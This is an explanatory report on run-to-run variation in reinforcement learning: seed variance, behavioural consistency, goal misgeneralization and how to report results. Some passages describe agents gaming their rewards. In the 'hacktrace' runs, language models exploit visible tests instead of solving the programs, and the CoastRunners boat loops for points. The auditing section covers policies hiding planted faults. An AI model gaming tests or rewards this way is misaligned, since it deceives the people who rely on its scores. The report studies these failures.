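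Some recent experiments show wide variation between runs of the same agent. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) reports 50 runs of a simple Q-learning agent on a simulated gene-therapy task. In 16 of them, the agent completed the required sequence of steps at most 15% of the time, while the rest had a broad range of higher returns. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses a language model to develop new learning algorithms, reports ten runs of one of them on MountainCar. Eight solved the task with returns between −154 and −121, and two failed with the minimum of −200. The variation is not always wide, though. In the same paper, three PPO runs on Hopper returned 3,575, 3,444 and 3,557.

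Bjorck and colleagues investigated why some runs fail and whether the failures are avoidable. They trained DrQ-v2, an agent that learns to control simulated bodies from camera images, 40 times on each of the five tasks where its results varied most. On the walking task, most of the variation came from a few runs that learned nothing early on and never recovered.

The researchers ruled out several plausible causes of the variation. They trained pairs of agents that shared their initial weights and first experiences but no other random choices. The correlation between the two scores was close to zero, so no starting point was reliably good or bad. Trained agents lost reward only gradually as more of their actions were replaced with random ones, so the task was not too sensitive to small mistakes either. Starting with an image-processing network that already worked did not reduce the variation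 much.

The failed runs had a numerical problem. The agent computes each action as tanh(x), which maps any number x into the range from −1 to 1. The slope of this function is 1 − tanh²(x), which is 1 at x = 0 but about 0.0002 at x = 5. Training updates to the policy are proportional to this slope. When x became very large, the agent always acted at full force in one direction, and the updates were too small to change that. All runs seemed to start with this problem, and most escaped it.

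The most effective single remedy was to limit the size of the last layer's input. The second-to-last layer produces a vector Λ, and the network divides it by its length, so the last layer receives Λ/‖Λ‖, which always has length 1. The researchers combined this with a penalty on large x and extra early training of the image-processing network. The table compares the original and modified agents over 40 seeds.

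| Task | Average return, original | Average return, modified | Standard deviation, original | Standard deviation, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 122 | 228 | 76 | 59 |
| Finger | 279 | 654 | 221 | 183 |
| Hopper | 176 | 231 | 90 | 41 |
| Reacher | 678 | 893 | 167 | 120 |
| Walker | 769 | 964 | 350 | 6 |

With a further change for tasks where reward is rare, the average standard deviation over 21 tasks fell to less than a third of the original. Returns also rose on most tasks, so the scores did not become more consistent simply because the agents got worse. Another remedy in the study reduced the average standard deviation on the five tasks from 181 to 105, but it also lowered the average return from 405 to 279.

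These results show that much of one agent's variation was avoidable, but not that the same is true of reinforcement learning in general. Variation fell dramatically on the walking task, where complete failures had accounted for most of it. Returns on these tasks cannot exceed 1,000, so an average of 964 also leaves little room for variation. On the finger task, the standard deviation fell by only 17%. Four of the five tasks with the most remaining variation had rare rewards, where an agent's early luck matters, as it does for the hill-climbing car. The modified agent also did worse than the original on two of the 21 tasks. Bjorck and colleagues note that they tested only one agent on one set of tasks, and that the right remedy probably depends on the algorithm.

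Failed runs belong in the results even when the cause is numerical, because anyone who uses the algorithm will get such failures at the same rate until someone repairs it.

### Repeated tests of one language model

Reinforcement learning is now also a standard way to train language models on problems with checkable answers. The model is the policy, an episode is one answer, and the score is usually the percentage of correct answers. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each question and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

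A language model usually generates text partly at random, so its score changes when the same test is repeated. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine fixed models 20 times each on mathematics problems. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points, which were largest on small tests. One test, AIME'24, has only 30 problems, so a single answer changes the score by 3.3 points. In a later comparison of more models under standard conditions, the standard deviations on AIME'24 were mostly between 2 and 8 points. Running the same model on different computing clusters changed its score by up to 8 points, even after averaging over repeated tests.

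This variation is between episodes, not training seeds, because the weights never changed. Averaging over more answers reduces it. Hochlehnert and colleagues did this and found no significant gain for most of the models that others had trained by reinforcement learning from one small reasoning model. DeepScaleR was an exception, raising the AIME'24 score from 28.7% to 37.0%. Models trained from base models without prior reasoning training improved more consistently. Each tested model came from one training run, so the results show whether that model improved, but not how reliably its training method would produce an improvement if repeated.

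### Repeated training of language models

Changing the training seed shifts a language model's score by anywhere from less than one point to about 40. *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (2026) trained a model with three billion weights on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Two of four GRPO runs collapsed to an accuracy of 7.7% while the others reached 43% to 47%, so the average of 26.4% was far from the result of any run.

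Scores varied much less between seeds in other experiments. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) and *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) each repeated GRPO training on mathematics with three seeds, and *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) also used three seeds for reinforcement learning on programming problems.

| Source | Score | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* | Countdown | 7.7% in two runs, 43% to 47% in two |
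| *Bringing Value Models Back* | Average of six mathematics tests | 49.5% to 50.2% |
| *Bringing Value Models Back* | AIME'24 alone | 24.2% to 26.5% |
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | Average of six mathematics tests | Standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.5 points |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | Hard programming problems | Standard deviation of at most 0.5 points for a large model, 0.7 to 1.0 for a smaller one |

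Language models start every run from the same trained weights, which removes one source of variation, and averaging over several tests reduces the noise in the scores. But three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. If results follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half to six times the measured value. An occasional collapse may also not occur in any of the three runs. When training is expensive, researchers often have no better estimate. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) used three runs of its main method to set the margin of error for comparing other runs.

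The timing of a collapse can depend on the training settings rather than the seed. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) trained a model on answers written by an older version of itself. At every learning rate that led to collapse, all three seeds collapsed at the same batch of training data. In other cases the seed matters, but the failure has an identifiable cause. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained models to play games of cooperation and reports that most of eight seeds learned to earn high rewards. In the poor runs, the probabilities computed while generating text no longer matched those computed during training. As with the saturated tanh, this numerical fault turned small differences between runs into complete failures, here by causing bad updates.

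### Gains that depend on the seed

Even a spread of one or two points between seeds matters when the expected improvement from a new method is about that size. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) reports a 5.1-point gain in one run of a model that carries out tasks on web pages. Six new runs averaged 49.7% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, compared with 49.1% before reinforcement learning, so the gain had been luck. The lucky run came from a grid of 18. The best of 18 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, which here would be 4.5 points.

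The training seed can change which of two methods scores higher on one measure of success but not on another. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compared GRPO with a modified version that gives more credit to unusual correct solutions. With one answer per problem, the modified version was 0.1 points worse, 1.0 better and 0.5 worse across three seeds. With 256 attempts per problem, it was better with every seed, by 3.4, 4.4 and 2.3 points. The paper's main experiment used the second of these seeds, which favoured the modified version most on both measures.

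An improvement can also be real but uncertain in size. In *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a new method beat GRPO on AIME'24 with all five seeds on one model, but the gain ranged from 8.9 to 17.4 points. On a second model, the gains with two seeds were 1.2 and 7.9 points.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, accepts a single run as evidence for some claims. One run can be enough to measure how fast a trained model generates text, because the researcher can repeat the measurement many times. It rejects a single run as evidence for a two-point gain in accuracy, since another run could easily differ by more than that.

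The seed can also affect what kind of solution a model learns. *hacktrace* (2026) reports ten runs in each of two settings for a model learning to write programs. In one setting, seven runs exploited the tests the model could see, ending with pass rates of at least 90% on those tests but less than 2% on the full set. Two runs collapsed to zero, and one did neither. In the other setting, which differed in one coefficient, seven runs ended with honest solutions and pass rates of 23% to 45% on the full set, two exploited the visible tests, and one collapsed. Comparing a single run from each setting could therefore have given a misleading picture of the coefficient's effect.

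Mendi and Bent (2026) found in *Why2Speak* that even the sign of a measured effect could depend on the seed. They trained a language model to write out its reasoning and then decide whether to speak up in a group conversation or stay silent. To test whether the content of the reasoning affected the decision, they cut the reasoning off halfway in one test and replaced it with neutral filler in another. The dependence gap is the share of decisions that changed with the filler minus the share that changed with the shortened reasoning. A positive gap means that half of the reasoning preserved more of the original decisions than the filler did. Before reinforcement learning, the gap was 0.403 − 0.277 = 0.126.

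They trained three models with a reward for correct decisions only, and three with a bonus for decisions that depended on the reasoning.

| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 |
| With bonus | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 |

Each of the six gaps was statistically significant, but the tests counted each conversation as one observation, so they show only that each gap holds for that particular trained model. To compare the rewards, Mendi and Bent treat each training run as one observation. The average gap is then 0.056 higher with the bonus, but the standard error is about 0.054, so this difference doesn't show that the bonus had any effect. With only the second seed, the bonus would have seemed to raise the gap by 0.18, and with only the third, to lower it by about 0.05.

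## Agents with the same score that behave differently

Changing the training seed can change how an agent plays without changing its score. Two agents that both score 900 points may play almost identically or have little else in common. Their scores are not enough to tell which, because adding up the rewards discards the information about how each agent earned them.

### Many patterns of play, one total

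An agent's expected return depends on how often it takes each action in each state, and on the reward each of those choices brings. Let N(s, a) be the average number of times per episode that the agent takes action a in state s. Then

J(θ) = Σ N(s, a) · r(s, a)

where the sum runs over every combination of state and action. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, use a version of this sum in which later steps count for less. The rewards belong to the task, so only the visit counts N differ between agents. N is a long list of numbers and J is a single number, so many different lists give the same total.

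In Cliff Walking without wind, the agent can stand on 37 squares and has four actions, so N has 148 entries. A return of −17 means only that the agent took 17 steps and never fell. There are 1,365 routes of that length that climb to the top row, come down again and never step left. Some follow the top row nearly all the way, while others stay beside the cliff for most of the crossing. Only the route along the edge achieves the best possible return, −13. A perfect score therefore identifies an agent's route only in a task with exactly one best way to play.

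Other tasks have many best ways to play, and Shihab and colleagues construct an extreme example. Their game sends the agent down one of M branches at random and gives a reward of 1 at every step, so every policy gets the highest possible score. They consider M policies, each of which takes an unusual action on one branch and the ordinary action everywhere else. The unusual action could be a harmless habit or a planted fault.

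Suppose an auditor can ask what the policy does in any state. An answer that shows nothing unusual rules out only one branch. Shihab and colleagues prove that an auditor who asks n questions identifies the policy with probability at most (n + 1)/M, where M is the number of branches. With 1,000 branches, an auditor who wants to be right 90% of the time needs at least 899 questions. The number of questions needed depends on how well the differences are hidden. If each answer ruled out half of the remaining policies, ten questions would be enough.

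### Two routes worth 100 points

Agents with equal scores can also respond very differently to the small changes in weights that training produces. Suppose a game has two routes to the exit, each ten steps long and worth 100 points. On the cliff route, eight of the steps run beside a drop, and a wrong action at any of them ends the game with 0 points. On the field route, a wrong action at any of the same eight steps only adds one step and subtracts one point. An agent trained on either route scores 100 in every game.

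Now suppose that a change to the weights flips each of those eight choices with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The cliff agent keeps its 100 points only if all eight choices stay the same, while the field agent loses a point for each flip:

cliff route: 100 × 0.9⁸ ≈ 43

field route: 100 − 8 × 0.1 = 99.2

| Chance of flipping each choice | Expected score, cliff route | Expected score, field route |
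|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92.3 | 99.9 |
| 0.05 | 66.3 | 99.6 |
| 0.1 | 43.0 | 99.2 |
| 0.2 | 16.8 | 98.4 |

On the cliff route, the changed agent scores either 100 or 0 in each game, so no game ends with its average score of 43. It would look unharmed in the 43% of games where it scores 100.

The calculation assumes that flips are equally likely on both routes, which probably makes the cliff agent look worse than it is. Beside the drop, the right action is worth 100 points more than the wrong one, while in the field the difference is one point. An agent that estimates these values well has a much larger action gap beside the drop, and Schaul and colleagues found in Catch that late changes were concentrated where the true gap was zero. If flips were 100 times rarer on the cliff route, with a probability of 0.001, both agents would average 99.2. Comparing the two agents therefore requires knowing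 how likely each mistake is and how many points it loses, neither of which can be determined from the score of 100.

### Measuring how differently two agents act

Hussing and colleagues define a measure of how much an algorithm's agents differ from one training run to the next. They take two policies πᵢ and πⱼ from independent runs and compare their action probabilities in the same states:

V = E[ D( πᵢ(·|s), πⱼ(·|s) ) ]

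E averages over pairs of runs and over the states s that the algorithm's trained policies visit, so differences in states that no policy reaches do not count. A low V means high behavioural consistency. An algorithm could achieve V = 0 by always producing the same useless policy, so the researchers always report V together with the return.

For D they use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(p, q) = Σ p(a) · ln( p(a) / q(a) )

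averaged over both orders of p and q. It is 0 for identical policies and has no upper limit. In robot tasks the actions are continuous, and the policy gives a bell curve for each dimension of the action. For two curves of equal width σ with centres a distance m apart, the divergence is m² / (2σ²). A divergence of 1 then means that the centres are about 1.4 widths apart. At 100 they are about 14 widths apart, and the two policies almost never choose similar actions.

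Hussing and colleagues trained agents on 18 simulated control tasks with 10 seeds each. They used two base algorithms, MAD-SAC and a stabilised version of SAC. MAD-SAC also trains its value networks on experience generated by a learned model of the environment. Both algorithms achieved high returns, but the divergence between runs was very large.

In a running task with a simulated cheetah, the researchers started three MAD-SAC policies from the same position and watched 25 steps. One began with a small hop, another walked first, and the third made a medium-sized hop followed by a larger jump. MAD-SAC performed well on this task, but its returns did not show that the policies moved differently.

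### Training runs to behave alike

Hussing and colleagues propose a method called Q-value Expectile Disagreement (QED) to reduce this divergence. It relies on their theorem, mentioned earlier, that a high enough temperature T limits how far two policies can differ. Let Δ be the largest difference between two runs' value estimates for any action in a state. If both policies choose actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/T), and T is at least Δ/κ, then

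D(πᵢ, πⱼ) ≤ 2κ

The proof splits the logarithm of pᵢ(a)/pⱼ(a) into two parts. One is the difference between the two values of action a, divided by T. The other comes from the constants that make each policy's probabilities add up to 1. Neither part can exceed Δ/T, which is at most κ.

The bound can be loose, as in the earlier choice between left and right. The update moved each value by 0.006, so Δ = 0.006. With T = 0.1, the theorem limits the divergence to 0.12, but the actual divergence is about 0.002.

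A training run normally has no access to the value estimates of other runs. Many algorithms, however, already train two value networks side by side to avoid overestimating values, and QED uses the disagreement between these two as a substitute. At each state in a policy update, it works as follows:

1. Draw eight actions from the current policy.
2. Compute how far the two value networks disagree about each action.
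3. Combine the eight disagreements into one number with an expectile, a kind of average in which disagreements above the result count nine times as much as those below it.
4. Divide by k · d to get the temperature, where d is the number of dimensions of the action and a smaller k makes the method stricter. Keep the result between a floor and a cap. The floor is the temperature that the base algorithm would have used.
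5. Train the policy to choose highly valued actions, with a bonus for randomness in proportion to the temperature.

When the two networks agree, the temperature falls to the floor and training proceeds as usual.

The theorem uses the largest disagreement over all actions, but QED samples only actions the policy would plausibly take. A search over every action would tend to find ones the agent has never tried, whose value estimates are unreliable. A high temperature T can cause the same problem. In a toy task with rewards peaking at actions −2 and 2, the researchers gave SAC data only on actions between −3 and 0. With T = 0.1, it learned to choose actions near −2. With T = 0.15, the policy spread over untried actions, the value network greatly overestimated them, and the policy drifted away from the reward.

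The table summarises the effect of QED on the two base algorithms. With a well-chosen k, divergence fell without loss of return. The losses of return in the table are for the strictest settings.

| | MAD-SAC | SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence between runs | About 100 times lower | About 100 times lower |
| Return at the strictest setting | About 5% lower | More than 10% lower |
| Variance of returns | Up to 50% lower | No similar reduction |

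The last row uses the width of a confidence interval for the average return. Hussing and colleagues explain that SAC did not improve here because some runs became unstable and failed to learn. A fixed high temperature also made MAD-SAC's runs more alike, but at the lowest divergence its average return was about 7% below QED's.

The hundredfold drop could have come from added randomness alone. By the formula m² / (2σ²), making both policies ten times as random cuts the divergence by a factor of 100, even if their average actions stay just as far apart. To check, the researchers measured the distance between the policies' actions over 100 steps, and this also fell considerably. On the cheetah task, all three policies trained with QED began with the same wide jump. The runs did become more alike, although the divergence often stayed above 1 in tasks with many action dimensions.

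The evidence for the substitute is also indirect. QED uses early disagreement between the two value networks to set the temperature in individual states, but the evidence compares whole tasks. Across the 18 tasks, this early disagreement accounted for 77% of the variation in disagreement between seeds. That shows it identifies the tasks where runs will differ, but not that it identifies the states where they will.

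Consistent runs are useful to developers because, if every run produces a different gait, they can't tell whether a new reward function or the seed changed it. But low divergence doesn't mean the agents are good, since ten agents that all take the cliff route in the same way have a divergence of zero.

### Harmless differences in style

Hussing and colleagues do not settle when differences between runs are worth keeping. Some clearly do no harm, such as whether an agent in an open field passes a tree on the left or the right. Training agents to agree on such choices may reduce their return somewhat and brings little benefit beyond predictability.

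A difference in style is harmless if the agents cope equally well with disturbances and would make equally good choices in new conditions, but return alone cannot show whether either is true. The three cheetah gaits may be equally sound, or one may be more prone to failure, as one of the two hopper gaits was.

### Equal scores and unequal robustness

Even a complete check of behaviour in the original task can miss a difference in robustness. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 networks to drive a simulated taxi that must deliver passengers without running out of fuel. The networks copied an optimal policy for completing five jobs and differed only in their training seeds.

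The researchers then used a model checker, a program that works out every state a policy can reach and the probability of each outcome. They found that 82 of the networks had the same score and behaved identically throughout the five-job task, always completing it. They then gave five of these networks more jobs and computed each one's probability of completing all the jobs.

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
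|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% |

With a sixth job, the taxi has to keep driving after completing five, which never happened in the original task. Training had not determined what the networks should do in that situation, and they behaved differently. A vote among the five policies always completed seven jobs but never eight. The experiment shows that policies that play identically in one task can behave very differently in another. It does not show how often this happens with agents that learn from reward, because Gross and colleagues trained these policies by imitation.

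*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the general problem. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. Nothing in the procedure favors the models that will also do well on other kinds of data, so an arbitrary choice such as the seed can determine which model it returns.

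Fifty image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds had an average accuracy of 75.9% on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, so accuracy varied about 24 times as much between seeds. A model's accuracy on the standard test was a poor guide to its accuracy on the altered images. When the brightness was changed instead, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points, so how much the seed matters depends on which condition changes.

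The same paper describes ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease from photographs that differed only in the random initial weights of their final training stage. Their accuracy varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. These models classify single images rather than choose sequences of actions, but the reasoning also applies to reinforcement learning, because a final score measures an agent's performance only under the test conditions.

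### Equal scores and different goals

An agent can also score well while doing something other than what its designers intended. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, not by making progress towards the finish. OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect how well a player raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

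The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet its average score was 20% higher than that of human players. A slightly clumsier version of this agent would have matched the human score, and the two would have looked equally good in a results table even though the agent never finished the race. DeepMind (2020) explains the result as a side effect of reward shaping, the practice of giving extra rewards for steps towards a goal. If designers choose these rewards badly, the policy that earns the most reward no longer reaches the goal.

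In CoastRunners the agent did what the reward encouraged. An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a game in which a character runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to get there reliably.

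When the researchers placed the coin at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It still avoided the obstacles, so it had kept its skill but behaved as if its goal was to move right. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, so no score from those levels could have distinguished the two goals.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level by making the wall passable. The agent ran through it in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall, but its value network's estimates were highest just before the wall. The policy and the value network had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

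Langosco and colleagues connect this result to underspecification, since several goals fit the training levels equally well. But unlike the image classifiers, their agents showed the same wrong behaviour across training seeds, apparently because "go right" was easier to learn. A small spread between seeds would therefore not have shown that the agents had learned the right goal, and making the runs more alike would not have helped.

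More varied training levels helped. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere.

### How rarely the goals need to differ

An agent that learns the wrong goal may score almost as well in training as one that learns the right goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a mouse in a maze where the cheese is usually in one corner. If returns range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is somewhere else in a fraction α of the levels, a mouse that always takes the best route to the corner has an average return at most α below the best possible, because it plays perfectly whenever the cheese is in the corner. With α = 0.01, the gap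 is at most 0.01, which ordinary variation between runs could easily hide.

In maze experiments, standard training produced agents that went to the corner where the cheese usually was, unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the training levels. In another maze, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, putting it away from the dish in about 1% of the training levels was enough to prevent the agent from learning to seek the dish.

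Abdel Sadek and colleagues then replaced the fixed mix of levels with methods that concentrate training on the levels with the highest regret, which is the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so it trains on more of those levels. In the corner maze, all versions of this approach worked when only 1% of the original levels had the cheese elsewhere. But the approach depends on good estimates of regret. In a more complex game with keys and chests, one version, which had to estimate the best possible return from the agent's own experience, did worse than standard training.

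Agents can also learn preferences that the reward doesn't specify. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze. Some agents trained on one target, and others on two in sequence. The researchers then placed pairs of objects in mazes, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

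The training reward did not determine these choices, but they were far from random. Brown and Young rated each object for each agent, much as chess players are rated. In about 90% of held-out pairs, the ratings correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first target persisted after training on the second, so agents with the same latest task could differ because of their earlier training.

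It is hard to predict which preference an agent will learn. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape in this case. Both experiments used PPO agents that saw the maze as an image, which suggests that the outcome depends on details of the objects or the training.

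### When the score is the goal

An agent's style of play is irrelevant if points are all that anyone wants from it, its weights will not change, and the test games are like the games it will play. Under these conditions, the cliff agent and the field agent are equally good. The looping boat is better at CoastRunners than the human players, and OpenAI calls its behaviour harmless in a video game. Many comparisons of algorithms on standard games measure only points under the tested conditions, and differences in style do not undermine them.

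The objection fails when the score is used to measure something else. OpenAI used CoastRunners to measure racing ability, but the score turned out not to measure it. A simulated robot's return mostly reflects its speed, but an engineer may also need a gait that doesn't wear out the joints. Language models have the same problem. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, mentions a training run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

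A final score is also unreliable when conditions will change. In CoinRun, the goal was to reach the coin, and the training score correctly measured how often the agent did so in the training levels. But that score did not apply to levels where the coin was somewhere else.

These two failures need different tests. Scoring the CoinRun agent on levels with randomly placed coins reveals its failure, because the reward still measures what the designers want. In CoastRunners, circling the lagoon earns more points than racing, so detecting the failure requires watching the boat or recording whether it finishes the race.

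## Reporting scores from several training runs

In the HalfCheetah experiments, the averages of two sets of five runs differed so much that one algorithm looked like two. More runs reduce this risk, and a short calculation gives the number of runs needed for a comparison.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

A test comparing two algorithms can raise a false alarm, by finding a significant difference between equally good algorithms, or it can miss a real difference. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of a miss, which they call 80% power. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer explain in *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) how these two risks determine the number of seeds needed.

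Suppose the final scores of both algorithms follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ between seeds, and their true averages differ by Δ. With n runs each, the measured difference has a standard error of σ√(2/n). It is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For 80% of measured differences to do so, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Solving for n gives

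n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (σ/Δ)² ≈ 15.7 · (σ/Δ)²

Detecting a difference of one standard deviation therefore takes 16 seeds per algorithm, and detecting half a standard deviation takes 63. With five seeds, a study can reliably detect only differences above about 1.8 standard deviations. The normal approximation slightly underestimates the number of seeds needed because it treats σ as known. A t-test, which allows for uncertainty about σ, needs 17 seeds instead of 16, and with five seeds the smallest difference it can reliably detect is about 2.0 standard deviations.

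*What Broke & Why* applies the same formula to training language models, where the standard deviation between seeds was about 5 percentage points.

| True difference | Seeds per algorithm | Difference if σ is 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 σ | 16 | 5 points |
| 0.6 σ | 44 | 3 points |
| 0.5 σ | 63 | 2.5 points |
| 0.4 σ | 99 | 2 points |

Many published gains are about 2 points, and the guide remarks that "almost nobody runs a hundred seeds".

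A researcher can estimate σ from a small pilot study. Colas and colleagues trained DDPG on HalfCheetah with random noise in either its actions or its weights. In a pilot with five seeds each, the averages were 3,523 and 4,905, but the difference was not significant in Welch's t-test, which allows for unequal spreads. They used the pilot's standard deviations to calculate a 51% chance of missing a difference of this size with five seeds and a 19% chance with ten. They then ran ten seeds each and found a significant difference. Their miss rates are for a one-sided test, in which the researcher predicts the winner in advance. For a two-sided test, the formula above gives 12 seeds.

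A small pilot tends to underestimate σ. With five runs, the estimate is about 6% too low on average, and it can easily be 40% too low. In one example from Colas and colleagues, a 40% error cuts the recommended number of seeds from 17 to 7. They advise running at least 20 pilot runs and then using more seeds than the formula gives. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests a pilot of about ten runs.

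False alarms occur even when researchers use significance tests correctly. In another comparison by Colas and colleagues, two sets of five HalfCheetah runs differed significantly (p = 0.031), although both came from the same DDPG code. They also tried the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the measured scores. With five seeds, it produced false alarms in about 10% of comparisons instead of the intended 5%, while Welch's test stayed closer to 5%. They therefore recommend Welch's test with a significance threshold below 5%, and advise against using the bootstrap on a single task with fewer than 20 runs.

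The risk of a false alarm also grows with the number of comparisons. In 20 independent comparisons of equally good algorithms, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The usual correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, this raises the number of seeds needed to detect a difference of one standard deviation from 16 to 30. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends a correction of this kind for studies with many algorithms and tasks.

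Giving both algorithms the same seeds could reduce these numbers. If matched runs have correlation ρ, their difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), so a high correlation would save many runs. However, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, ran one Atari agent twice with the same 100 seeds and found little correlation between the two sets of scores. Matching seeds is unlikely to help much in such cases.

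### Selecting the best run

If an algorithm's scores follow a normal distribution, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, the best of five 1.16, and the best of ten about 1.5. With the earlier DDPG scores on HalfCheetah (an average of 3,596 and a standard deviation of 1,102), the best of ten runs would average about 5,290. A paper that reported only the best run would, on average, overstate the algorithm's mean score by about 47%.

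Agarwal and colleagues reject the argument that reporting the best run is justified because users would also train several agents and keep the best. They argue that "train ten and keep the best" is a different algorithm, and that ten runs are only one trial of it. Measuring it properly would take several groups of ten runs, and a fair comparison would also allow the rival algorithm ten attempts.

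Tuning an algorithm's settings creates the same bias. The paper on SUNRISE, an Atari method, reported the best of eight configurations for each game, with three runs per configuration. Agarwal and colleagues imitated this procedure with an older agent, DER, using a setting that changed nothing. DER's score rose enough to explain much of SUNRISE's published advantage. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing settings with one group of seeds and reporting only runs with new seeds.

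### Which checkpoint to report

A training run produces many checkpoints, and the choice among them affects the reported score.

| Reported score | What it describes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Final checkpoint | The agent left when training stops on schedule | Depends on the last few updates |
| Best checkpoint | The agent a user could pick by testing during training | The score used to pick it is too high |
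| Average of late checkpoints | The usual level of play late in the run | Describes no single agent and hides swings |

Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, compared three ways of choosing a checkpoint. One kept the last checkpoint, and another kept the one with the best average over the 50 most recent training episodes. The third, validation, periodically tested checkpoints on five separate episodes and kept the best. This extra testing required about 20% as many resources as the training. For the comparison, they trained PPO on seven control tasks with 30 seeds each and estimated the true quality of every checkpoint from 500 start states.

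Selecting by validation gave a better policy than each of the other rules in about 66% of comparisons and tied in about 8%. Its advantage was largest when performance had fallen far below its earlier peak. But the last checkpoint was often good enough. Echevarrieta and colleagues scored each selected policy from 0, the worst policy of the run, to 1, the best available. They divided each run into three phases, and the last checkpoint had a median score above 0.75 in 20 of the 21 combinations of task and phase.

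The reported score for the winning checkpoint, like that for the best of several agents, should come from a new test. Echevarrieta and colleagues tested their chosen checkpoints on start states they had not used for validation. A comparison of two algorithms should also use the same selection rule and testing budget for both.

Averaging each run's score over late checkpoints makes comparisons between algorithms more precise. Suppose these averages have a standard deviation of 20 across seeds, and a single checkpoint typically deviates from its run's average by another 20. Final-checkpoint scores then have a standard deviation of √(400 + 400), or about 28. Averaging 20 checkpoints reduces this to √(400 + 400/20), or about 20.5, if the deviations are independent. Because the number of seeds needed is proportional to the variance, averaging would almost halve the number needed. In practice the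 reduction is smaller, because neighbouring checkpoints usually have similar scores.

In the gene-therapy experiments in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, the returns of a typical DQN run had a standard deviation of 5 to 21 points over the last 20 checkpoints, depending on the version and the task. For the paper's own method, it was at most 0.6. When the researchers scored only the final checkpoint, DQN's results varied more between seeds, but their method still scored higher than the DQN version they compared it with.

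### Combining scores from many games

Agarwal and colleagues recommend several tools for studies with three to ten runs on each of many tasks. The table gives normalised scores for two invented algorithms, A and B, from four runs on each of two games, followed by several summaries of those scores.

| | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 |
| Game 2 | 0.8, 0.9, 1.2, 9.5 | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 |
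| Mean | 1.75 | 0.76 |
| Interquartile mean | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Runs above 0.5 | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
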